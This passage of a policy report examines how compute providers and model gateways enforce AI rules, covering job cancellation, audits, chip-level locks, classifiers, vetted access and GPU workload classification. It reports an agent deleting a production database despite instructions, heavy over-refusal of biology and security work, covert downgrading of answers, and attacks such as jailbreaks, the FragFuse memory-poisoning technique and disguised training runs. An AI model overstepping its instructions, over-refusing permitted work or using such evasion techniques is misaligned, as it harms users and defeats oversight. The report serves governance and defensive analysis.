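Many large customers rent whole machines and run their own copy of Slurm or Kubernetes. The provider then has to apply the tests when it hands over the machines, and it counts every hour the customer has them, whether or not they are in use. This is less precise than measuring each job, but the customer cannot edit the record.

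### Stopping a job that is already running

Refusing to start a job is simple, but stopping a running one takes a separate command because lowering a limit usually doesn't affect work already under way. Kubernetes applies a new quota only to new requests. Slurm enforces a lower limit on new jobs but does not cancel running ones to meet it.

If officials order a provider to cut off a customer on day 20 of the 29-day run described above, and the provider only sets the customer's quota to zero, the run continues for nine more days and finishes. To stop it, the provider has to cancel the job. In Slurm, deleting the customer's account record immediately cancels everything the customer has running or waiting. Kueue can preempt a job, which deletes its active programs and frees the chips.

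If the "safe" option is off, Slurm also kills every running job in the group when the group uses up its total allowance. This enforces the cap strictly, but it may destroy useful work over a small overrun. With the option on, Slurm won't kill a running job for exceeding a limit, even if the administrator lowers the limit after the job starts. A law that tells providers to "enforce a cap" should therefore specify whether running jobs may finish.

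A training run that is stopped abruptly loses only the work done since its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. Developers save checkpoints regularly because chips often fail in large clusters. Slurm can also give a preempted job a grace period, which is zero by default, and can return the job to the queue. Requeueing would suit a temporary suspension, since the run could resume if the customer won its appeal.

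Checkpoints also make a stop less final. By day 20 the customer has a model that is more than two-thirds trained and can copy it to another provider. To prevent that, the first provider would have to freeze the customer's storage as well as its access to chips. A scheduler cannot freeze storage, and doing so is a much harsher step because it cuts the customer off from its own data.

### What the records leave out

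The only record an account system or a scheduler has of a job's purpose is what the customer declared, and Egan and Heim acknowledge that these declarations are hard to verify.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing the declared purpose with the customer's business records. For example, a small biology laboratory that used an enormous amount of computing might warrant a call. They rate the check's effectiveness as low because a determined buyer can set up or acquire a front company in a suitable line of business. They also warn that some of the most worrying uses, including weapons development, may not take an exceptional amount of computing, in which case those customers would never reach the threshold.

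The records don't show what data a job used or which model it started from. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train it, according to research cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so a customer could download a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, use less than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to change its behaviour, and stay under the example limit. A developer could also train a large model, keep it private, and use its answers to train a smaller one under the limit.

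A provider's count also excludes what the customer rents elsewhere. The same survey repeats a calculation about BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train. On paper, someone could divide that run into 58 pieces of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP each. A cumulative count would catch them if they all ran under one name at one provider, but not if they ran under 58 unconnected names or at enough different companies. The calculation doesn't account for how well a model would train in pieces, which depends on the connections between the clusters.

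### Auditing providers and pooling their records

Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits" to check whether providers keep to limits on what they supply. The provider would gather its records of which customer had which chips, its bills, and any utilisation or power readings. It would apply the FLOP formula to each customer, add up all the customer's jobs, and compare the result with the hours it billed. Twice a year, it would send the figures to BIS (the US export-control agency) or an approved auditor.

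These audits are too slow to stop a training run. A 29-day run that began on the first day of a reporting period would end about five months before the report was due. The audits are better suited to catching a provider that has been letting customers exceed their limits. They could also be used for the November rule, which came out after the proposal. The auditor would then need the largest number of chips in use at any one time, because a six-month total might not reveal a brief peak.

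Comparing usage records with bills exposes careless bookkeeping, but a dishonest provider could leave some chips out of both. Inspectors would need to visit and count the machines, and even that can fail. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme involved filling a site with non-working replica servers with genuine-looking labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should therefore check that the machines work as well as count them.

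BIS probably cannot do this work alone. The administration requested $450 million for the agency for 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not be enough. They propose using private auditors accredited by BIS, but no such accreditation system exists yet.

An audit of one provider still misses what the customer rents from others, so both papers recommend that providers share information. US banks already exchange information about suspected money laundering. Cloud companies would find this harder, because antitrust law restricts what competitors may tell each other and lists of big customers are commercially sensitive. Egan and Heim point out that US antitrust authorities have accepted well-designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats. They ask for similar guidance on computing, or for a statute that permits sharing.

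Private set intersection could limit what the companies reveal. Two providers each submit an encrypted customer list and learn only which customers they have in common. They could then add up those customers' usage. Company names would be too easy to change, so the lists should probably contain the identity numbers of beneficial owners. The exchange would also have to run continuously to affect whether a job starts. A customer that uses 60 per cent of its allowance at each of two providers passes both providers' tests, and a report six months later comes too late to stop its jobs.

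### Limits built into the chip

All these controls depend on the company running the scheduler wanting to obey the rule. Engineers have therefore proposed building the limit into the chip, where it would also apply to developers that own their hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how several such limits might work.

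With attested metering, a protected circuit counts the chip's activity and signs the reading with a secret key unique to that chip. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the reading came from that chip and nobody has altered it. This would replace the provider's guess about utilisation with a measurement. A developer could still hand over readings from only some of its chips, so a regulator would also need proof of which chips had worked together.

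Offline licensing, which the proposed Compute Pause Button also relies on, restricts a chip once it uses up its allowance. In one version, the chip drops to 1 per cent of its speed when the licence expires. Intel has already sold a similar system for unlocking features on its processors. Remote disablement uses the same mechanism to punish or contain, because an authority can refuse to renew the licence if chips turn up in a forbidden country.

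*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, which would handle everything going in and out and could enforce rules that its controllers update. Updates might be due every three months, and the second processor would block the chip if the owner failed to install one. Breaking open the case would erase the chip's secret keys and might destroy the chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules.

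In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 mechanisms by how close they were to use. The ones most relevant here come out as follows:

| Mechanism | What it does | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's usage and billing records | Count chip-hours for each customer | Deployable now |
| Cloud access control | Lets a provider suspend an account or withhold chips | Deployable now |
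| KYC checks | Connect accounts to verified owners | Near-term |
| On-chip metering | Counts operations inside the chip | Needs research and development |
| Licences enforced by hardware | Stop or slow a chip when its allowance runs out | Needs research and development |
| Remote disablement | Lets an authority stop a chip from a distance | Needs research and development; politically speculative |
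| Joint approval by several parties | Holds a large training run until all of them have signed | Speculative |

"Near-term" means the idea still needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks get this rating because coordination between providers is difficult, although a single provider could start checking customers tomorrow. "Needs research and development" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype. The ratings are one author's judgements from published work, and the author took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

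An estimate cited there is that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to reach data centres. If they had started in April 2026, the meters would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, which a cooperative provider could use much sooner. But Nvidia built them for debugging, and the software that controls the chip can access them, so their readings would be weak evidence if the owner wanted to cheat.

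The size of the locks is unlikely to be the obstacle. One design spreads 10,000 small locks across a chip, each with up to 40,000 transistors, for a total of up to 400 million, or half a per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. According to the taxonomy, 40,000 transistors per lock is probably too few once designers add protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

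The lock may not need to be perfect. To deter companies, it only has to cost more to break than the rule costs to obey. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the lock on a single chip, but repeating the work on thousands would be impractical, and inspectors might find traces of it. The greater danger from a government is a hidden weakness added during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would have it.

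A cloud provider would need its account system even with a perfect chip, because the chip can count operations but has no record of who is renting it. If three customers use the same machine in a month, the first could use up the machine's licence and leave nothing for the other two, unless the provider had divided the allowance among them beforehand.

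## What a model API or deployment gateway can enforce

A gateway in front of a model can allow or block each request separately, whereas a scheduler can only allow or stop a whole job. The gateway can block a customer's question about making a nerve agent and then pass the same customer's question about tax to the model.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a small security firm's software sends a model some computer code and asks it to find the flaws. A gateway that applied every kind of rule would handle the request in seven steps:

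1. Authenticate the sender by matching the API key to an account.
2. Look up the account's entitlements: the models, regions and tools it may use, its volume limits and any special approvals.
3. Evaluate the policy-as-code, which compares the request with those entitlements.
4. Screen the input with a classifier, a smaller AI model trained to tell permitted text from prohibited text.
5. Run the request on the model the customer chose, or reroute it to a weaker one.
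6. Screen the output.
7. Log the request, the decision and the rule behind it.

A rule in the third step might be "allow if the account is active, the region is on its list and every requested tool is on its list". The gateway doesn't need to run any AI model to reject a request that fails this test.

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, recommends separating enforcement from decision-making, as ordinary computer security does. An enforcement point intercepts the request and carries out the decision. A separate decision point makes that decision using rules kept in their own store, so an administrator can change a rule without rewriting the application. The decision can also require a further step, such as removing personal data before the request goes on. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi propose a gateway that can permit, modify or deny a request, or escalate it to a person.

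Rules can conflict. One may forbid an AI agent from sending email while another requires it to alert an emergency contact if a user talks about self-harm. Hospitals have long dealt with such conflicts through "break-the-glass" rules, which let an emergency doctor open the chart of a patient who isn't theirs. Baracaldo considers them an open problem for AI applications, because software can check formal rules for contradictions but most AI policies are written in ordinary prose.

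### Checks with a fixed answer

A model API or gateway can apply what Baracaldo calls hard enforcement to identity, region, request rate and permitted tools, meaning that the same facts always produce the same decision. But a fixed check is only as reliable as the recorded facts it uses, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

On 12 June the US government put export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. Anthropic had to bar foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect at once and the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Most users had no access to Fable 5 until 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls. The rule was clear and a gateway could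 have applied it instantly, but the accounts didn't contain users' nationality.

Region checks have a milder version of this problem. According to *Beyond Training*, Anthropic's customers can choose to have their requests processed only in the United States. The evidence from such settings shows where the provider admitted and routed a request, but doesn't prove which chip processed it.

Rate limits are easier to enforce because the gateway counts requests itself. *Beyond Training* gives Anthropic's published limits as of May 2026. A customer in the lowest tier could send 50 requests a minute, or 72,000 a day, and one in the fourth tier could send 4,000 a minute, or 5.76 million a day. OpenAI's five paid tiers opened to customers who had spent $5, $50, $100, $250 and $1,000 respectively. These tiers sort customers by commercial criteria, and anyone with $1,000 could meet OpenAI's highest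 spending requirement.

A rate limit works against misuse that takes many requests, such as distilling a rival model from a model's answers, but it does nothing about a single dangerous question. Suppose a distiller needs 10 million answers. One account in Anthropic's lowest tier would take 139 days to collect them, long enough for somebody to notice, but a thousand such accounts would take less than three and a half hours. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that distillers use thousands of fake accounts, so the limit does little unless the provider can link the accounts.

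Counting usage at the gateway also captures the computing a model does when answering, which training thresholds miss. A developer can make a smaller model perform like a larger one by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that spends more computing on each answer. Providers already bill for reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working towards an answer, so they could use the same meters to enforce a legal cap on those tokens for unverified customers.

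Tool permissions matter most for agents, which can edit files or send messages as well as write text. Baracaldo describes a coding agent that deleted a production database even though its instructions clearly told it to change nothing. Baracaldo uses the term "Pretty Please" enforcement for writing a rule into the prompt and hoping the model complies. If the agent's account had lacked permission to delete anything, a fixed check would have blocked the deletion regardless of the model's reasoning.

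### Checks that have to guess

A gateway can enforce a list of forbidden words exactly, but many AI rules cover things that no list can define, such as hate speech or help with a biological weapon. To enforce those rules, the gateway needs a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to break them. The operator sets the probability at which the gateway acts.

Anthropic sets out what is in and out of scope for each classifier in a document it calls a constitution, then trains the classifier on examples based on that document. The Fable 5 classifiers check every request and whatever else the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

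Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block some requests it believes are harmless, and calls this a safety margin. A user who finds a small way around the classifiers will probably only get an answer from within the margin, still some way from anything dangerous. The margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The dispute that led to the June export controls was about this margin. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, because older and weaker models could do the same. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

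It is uncertain how well such classifiers withstand a determined attacker. Anthropic offered outsiders a bounty for breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, they found no universal jailbreak (a prompt that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour), but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people using them.

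Weaker guards have failed against FragFuse, an attack that splits a forbidden instruction into pieces and hides them among harmless material in an agent's long-term memory. Baracaldo reports that it defeated four agents whose access rules were in their prompts, as well as three separate AI systems built to guard agents.

The law would also need to specify who runs the filter. *Beyond Training* found a different arrangement at each of four providers. Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, Anthropic runs its own on its servers, Google lets customers set the blocking threshold for each of four kinds of harm, and OpenAI offers a free moderation service that customers call separately. A filter that the customer has to call or configure helps an honest business stop its users from misusing the model, but it won't stop a customer who wants harmful answers.

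### How much delay the checks add

Looking up a key or comparing a number with a limit takes little computation. A classifier should take longer because it runs a second AI model over the text, though Anthropic's announcements about Fable 5 don't give a figure. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi set a design target of under 100 milliseconds for the whole sequence, from intercepting a request to recording the decision. They based this target on the speed of existing proxy servers and have not tested it.

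The latency target also looks optimistic for some of the proposed checks. One of the four classifiers would compare the model's answers with databases of verified facts, and because the classifiers run in parallel, the gateway has to wait for the slowest. Cases sent to a person would take minutes at best.

If a gateway did meet the target, few users would notice the delay. For an agent that made 500 tool calls, each with its own check, the checks would add 50 seconds to a task that might last hours.

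To screen output, a gateway can hold back the whole answer until the classifier has read it, but this makes the user wait. It can instead check the answer as it appears. The user then sees the first words sooner, but may read part of an answer that the gateway goes on to block. Anthropic has billing rules for answers that its classifiers cut off partway, so at least some of its checks work this way.

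### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier has trouble with rare events. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the rest. It then produces

100 × 0.95 = 95 true alarms, and

99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000 false alarms.

The filter wrongly flags only one harmless request in a thousand, but there are a million harmless requests for every harmful one, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real.

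Even with a much better filter, most alarms would be false. If the false-alarm rate fell tenfold, to 0.01 per cent, about 10,000 false alarms would remain and roughly one alarm in 106 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in a million.

The harm done by false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. If each alarm closes an account or sends a report to the police, the service harms about a thousand innocent customers for every guilty one. If an alarm only leads to a second look, 100,000 of them may be tolerable. The same filter can be good enough for choosing which requests to review but unfit for closing accounts. A legal requirement to "detect 95 per cent of harmful requests" would leave out the false-alarm rate, which matters most to innocent customers.

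### Reviewing alarms in stages

Staged review uses a cheap filter on everything and saves the slower, more careful checks for what it flags. Say a larger model rereads each flagged request along with the rest of the conversation. It correctly keeps 90 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly keeps 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Human reviewers then examine what is left, confirming 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly confirming 2 per cent of the others. These rates are invented, but they show how the numbers change:

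| Stage | Harmful requests remaining | Harmless requests remaining |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Flagged by the first filter | 95 | About 100,000 |
| Kept by the larger model | About 86 | About 1,000 |
| Confirmed by people | About 81 | About 20 |

By the end, four out of five confirmed cases are real. At ten minutes a case, the reviewers need about 180 hours, compared with nearly 17,000 if they had read every alarm from the first filter. But the service now misses 19 harmful requests instead of 5, because each stage lets a few more through.

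The calculation assumes that the stages make different mistakes. If the second model is a bigger version of the first, a prompt that gets past one may well get past both. For much the same reason, Baracaldo advises against using a model to guard itself.

Another kind of second stage examines accounts instead of single requests. Suppose a million accounts sent those 100 million requests, 100 each. An innocent account would have 0.1 false alarms on average, and if false alarms fell at random, only about four innocent accounts would have four or more. If five accounts had sent the 100 harmful requests, 20 per account, each would have about 19 alarms. A reviewer who opened only the accounts with at least four alarms would find all five harmful accounts and about four innocent ones.

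In practice, though, false alarms cluster on certain accounts rather than falling at random. A virologist's routine questions often look suspicious, so the innocent accounts with the most alarms will belong to scientists and security researchers who have good reasons to ask. Counting alarms by account also misses someone who asks a single dangerous question or spreads the questions over many accounts.

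The service also has to decide whether to hold flagged requests during review or answer them first. If it holds all 100,000, nearly all the people waiting have done nothing wrong. If it answers first and reviews later, it can still close an account, but the user already has any harmful answer. Anthropic does some of this later analysis and began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to support it, which reduces users' privacy.

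### Sending doubtful requests to a weaker model

Rerouting makes a false alarm less disruptive. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's apps by default pass it to a less capable Claude Opus model and tell the user. The security firm with the code to check would still get an answer, though perhaps a slightly worse one. Software that uses the API receives a refusal unless its developer has set up a fallback. At the launch on 9 June 2026, rerouting covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Anthropic now also lists a narrow set of tasks in developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips.

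Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but it did not say how many of those flags were justified. If the rate is close to 5 per cent, few businesses could refuse that many customers outright, and giving them a weaker answer is easier.

The burden fell heavily on a few professions because Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months. In August the company rewrote the biology classifier's constitution with outside experts and retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's tests. Fable 5 now usually answers questions about people's own blood tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and drug design still fall back to an Opus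 model, and Anthropic advises professional biologists not to rely on Fable 5.

In September, Fable 5.1 brought about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic attributes part of the drop to a rule change. The new model is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, which the company previously blocked, but not to write code to exploit them. Better judgement by the classifier therefore can't account for the whole drop.

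Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, who found that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent testing organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to the weaker model.

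Anthropic's test results give a rough measure of how much safeguards reduce a model's performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent. For the current pair, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores of 74.6 and 75.3 per cent, respectively, on a test of scientific research tasks. These losses are modest when averaged over many tasks, but a user whose whole job is penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission) loses much more.

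Rerouting is fair only if users know about it. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company backed down the day after the launch, when AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Customers who aren't told that they received a weaker answer won't know to complain or correct a mistake. Hidden limits might slow attackers, who can learn from visible blocks, but they leave honest customers worse off than an open refusal would.

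Anthropic also discourages attackers from probing its filters by charging for some requests that it blocks before giving any output, including those its biology and distillation classifiers stop. It limits the charge to the categories with the fewest false alarms, but a few innocent users still pay for requests it refuses.

### Vetted access

Vetting customers is another way to reduce false alarms. A provider checks a customer once, and the gateway can then look up that customer's status for each request instead of guessing their motives from the text. Once vetted, a virologist whose requests repeatedly set off false alarms would go on a list of customers with looser filters.

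In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a very short list of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It was the first of Anthropic's models that the company thought too dangerous for general use. Anthropic then extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. In June everyone with access to Mythos Preview could move to Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic says security teams and life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes. The biology programme removes only the restrictions that get in the way of life scientists' work.

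Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI also moved in April from restricting what models do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refuses vetted users less often. Approved defenders get fewer refusals from its classifiers, but OpenAI still restricts requests that could cause real harm.

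The current version of the programme is called Daybreak Trusted Access. OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. An approved customer must send requests from the approved organisation and project. For the model GPT-6.1 Terra, each request must also include a setting that asks for the looser safeguards, or the standard ones apply. That seems sensible, because it prevents an approved firm's ordinary chatbot from running with the looser safeguards by accident.

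OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* accepts only selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, and considers their biosafety and security controls. A university laboratory without an agreement cannot join, however good its biosafety record. It remains subject to OpenAI's standard safeguards, which the company acknowledges can cause researchers a lot of friction.

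Vetting has weaknesses. A dishonest employee at a vetted firm, or a thief who steals its API key, also gets the looser filters. AI companies also set the admission criteria themselves. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government in September about admitting any organisations outside the United States. Access to the best defensive tools therefore depended partly on a customer's country, which disadvantages a hospital in Kenya that faces the same hackers as one in Ohio.

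### Which adversaries a gateway can stop

*Beyond Training*, a September 2026 paper by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, is the most systematic attempt so far to rate these controls. It covers 20 mechanisms that act when a model answers a request, six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari compared academic proposals with documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and, less closely, Amazon. Ansari gave each mechanism one of four readiness ratings, choosing the more cautious rating where sources disagreed.

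Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms rest on technology that at least one major provider already runs commercially. That includes all seven for enforcement. Ansari also rated every mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of skill and resources with four roles: the model's developer, the deployer who runs it for others, the user, and someone who retrains it. The enforcement mechanisms come out as follows:

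| Mechanism | Example in service in May 2026 | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing and access control | OpenAI's usage tiers | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Output filtering | Google's adjustable harm filters | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Limits on where a model runs | Anthropic's US-only setting | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Rate limits | Anthropic's requests per minute | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
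| Permissions for agents' actions | Anthropic's checks on the inputs to tools | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Tool sandboxes | OpenAI's isolated workspace for agents | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Off-switches | Anthropic's steps from slowing an account to closing it | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

No enforcement mechanism is adequate against more than three of the 12. In this taxonomy, "deployable" means that the underlying technology is on sale, so a regulator would be wrong to read it as "effective".

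A second person independently rated the readiness of seven of the 20 mechanisms, chosen at random. The two raters agreed exactly on five, and the second was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. With only seven items, one more disagreement would have changed either number considerably. The second person didn't rate the mechanisms against adversaries, so the adversary ratings are one person's judgement.

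Those judgements are mostly plausible. Of the 20 mechanisms, 13 are adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user, and three against a user with a state's resources. Providers built most of these controls to stop casual misuse.

Retraining a model can remove its refusals. *Beyond Training* therefore rates output filtering as inadequate against a moderately skilled retrainer, but adds that controls outside the model can survive. If the retrained model still runs on a provider's servers, the provider's separate classifier still checks its answers, and the provider can still close the account. This is a good reason to enforce policy in the gateway as well as through the model's training.

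No mechanism is adequate against a state that deploys a model itself, because the state can run the model on its own machines, where nobody else's gateway receives the requests. Anyone with an open-weight model and enough chips can do the same. Of the twenty mechanisms, seventeen are inadequate and three are partial: attestation from secure hardware, cryptographic signatures on an agent's tool calls, and rate limits.

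The partial rating for rate limits looks generous. *Beyond Training* defends it by arguing that a state would still need a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. That holds for a government that needs Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers, but a government with its own large data centre and a copy of the model could ignore those companies' quotas. If it rented the data centre instead, the owner could see the chips' power draw, memory use and network traffic, but not the prompts.

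## Whether a provider can tell what a chip is doing without reading customer data

The owner of a data centre needs to interpret those readings if the law treats training and inference differently. Many proposals would do this by restricting large training runs and leaving companies free to run the models they already have. An owner that can't tell training from inference has to rely on what the customer says or restrict both.

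Workload classification means inferring from telemetry or other signals whether a chip is training a model, running one or doing something else. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and point out that inspectors could always stop violations at a known site by cutting its power. Reliable classification would let permitted work continue instead, which should make governments more willing to sign. Their scheme combines classification with inspectors, cameras and repeat runs of declared jobs. Cloud companies need classification too, because they can detect customers who split a training run between providers only if each provider can recognise training on its own machines.

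### What training does to a chip

To answer a request, a chip makes a forward pass, running the text through the model's parameters to calculate an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, and then an update to the parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it.

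*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) correctly argues that no disguise can remove the extra work of training, because a job without it wouldn't train anything. But a provider doesn't know how much text a chip has processed, so it can't tell from the total work alone whether the chip was training. A chip that has run at full power for an hour could have trained on one million words or read three million.

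A snapshot of how hard a chip is working isn't enough to tell whether it is training a model, either. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training setups on an Nvidia H100, and in 101 of them the balance between arithmetic and memory traffic fell within the range typical of training. Classifiers therefore rely heavily on how the readings change over time.

During a parameter update, memory speed limits the chip, so its power draw dips briefly. When many chips train one model together, they all compute and then all exchange results, so their combined power draw rises and falls about once a second. Power draw during inference is usually less regular because requests arrive at unpredictable times. The first phase of inference, reading the prompt, takes heavy arithmetic and can closely resemble training, while the second, generating the answer, depends more on memory speed.

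### Reading the chip's own counters

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, published in June 2026, uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, taken once a second. They cover how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic into and out of the chip. None of them contains the customer's code, data or model. Collecting them doesn't measurably slow the job, whereas a more detailed profiling tool in an earlier study added at least 1,200 per cent to running time.

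The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other activities such as video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and sitting idle. They disguised 421 of the training runs. The classifier is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer, and it judges 30 seconds of readings at a time.

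The classifier labelled 98.2 per cent of these windows correctly. It recognised 98.9 per cent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others as training. In separate tests on each GPU model, with that model excluded from the classifier's training data, accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. This is encouraging for a provider about to install new chips, although the training data probably included many of the same jobs run on other hardware.

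Suppose a provider runs 10,000 legitimate jobs that involve no training. If it judged each job on a single window, it would wrongly flag

10,000 × 0.0306 = 306 jobs.

An hour-long job has 120 separate windows, though, and a provider that reacted to any one flag would do much worse. If the errors were independent, the share of innocent jobs with at least one flag would be

1 − (1 − 0.0306)<sup>120</sup> ≈ 0.976,

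or about 9,760 of the 10,000. The provider could wait until most of a job's windows were flagged, and with independent errors almost no innocent job would reach that point. But errors probably cluster, because some kinds of inference look like training from start to finish. In the extreme case, where every error fell on such jobs, about 306 customers would trip the stricter rule as well. Rahman and Tajdari report errors by window rather than by job, so a provider can't yet know where in this range it would land.

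Even 306 false flags would far outnumber the real cases, as false alarms do at a gateway. If ten other customers were secretly training and the classifier caught them all, about 97 per cent of its flags would still be wrong. Requiring a higher probability of training before flagging a job would flag fewer honest customers but miss more hidden training.

### Measuring the current from outside

The power cable carries much of the same information. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 ordinary five-second recordings at ten million readings a second, covering 17 open-weight language models and 25 non-AI workloads.

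One classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on language models it had not been trained on. The parameter update was the clearest sign of training. The classifier was still about 95 per cent accurate using only one reading in 256, so a much slower instrument might be enough.

Two design choices may limit how well the result applies to real workloads. The researchers adjusted some jobs so that every training recording contained at least one complete parameter update. A real run whose updates take longer might need a longer recording. The inference jobs only processed prompts, while a commercial service spends much of its time generating answers.

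Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, later tested the two published versions of this classifier on new recordings from the same type of chip. The version trained only on ordinary jobs completely missed the hardest hidden training run. The version also trained on disguised jobs caught that run, but it flagged every window of lawful prompt reading as training. The new recordings used a different model and slightly different equipment, so these results don't refute the original 97 per cent. They do mean a provider would have to test a classifier on its own machines and customers' work before relying on it.

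### When the customer disguises the job

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and retrained the classifier to recognise them. A classifier trained without examples of disguises missed one kind entirely, but after training on examples of a kind, it caught every later case of that kind.

A provider won't normally have such examples, since the jobs that fool it are the ones it doesn't notice. The more realistic test is to leave one family of disguises out of the training data and see whether the classifier recognises it anyway. Across the 18 families that Rahman and Tajdari designed without studying the classifier's internals, average accuracy was 95.2 per cent. Adding two families designed with that inside knowledge brought the average down to 92.2 per cent, and the hardest family scored only 42.6. (Gargiulo and Kulp quote the average as 98.2 per cent, which is the figure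 for the whole collection of runs.)

An average over 20 disguises overstates how well the provider would do, because a company trying to hide a run would choose the disguise that works best. Even so, a provider that flags only 42.6 per cent of a hidden run's 30-second windows could still catch most hidden runs. A day has 2,880 such windows, so the provider would see about 1,230 flags a day on the hidden run and, at the ordinary error rate, about 90 on an innocent job. It could easily notice the difference, provided that the misses are spread over many runs and not concentrated in a few.

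Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of disguised training, using four strategies. When they held out one strategy at a time, their classifier caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the fourth between 48 and 88 per cent of the time, or at least 98 per cent with an extra rule based on the power dip during a parameter update. They designed that rule after seeing which disguise was hardest to catch, so it may work less well against new disguises.

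Disguise also slows training. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, the four strategies cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. A 30-day run would take between 42 and 98 days on the same chips. That delay would be a serious setback for a leading developer racing its competitors, but a patient customer with a smaller model might accept it.

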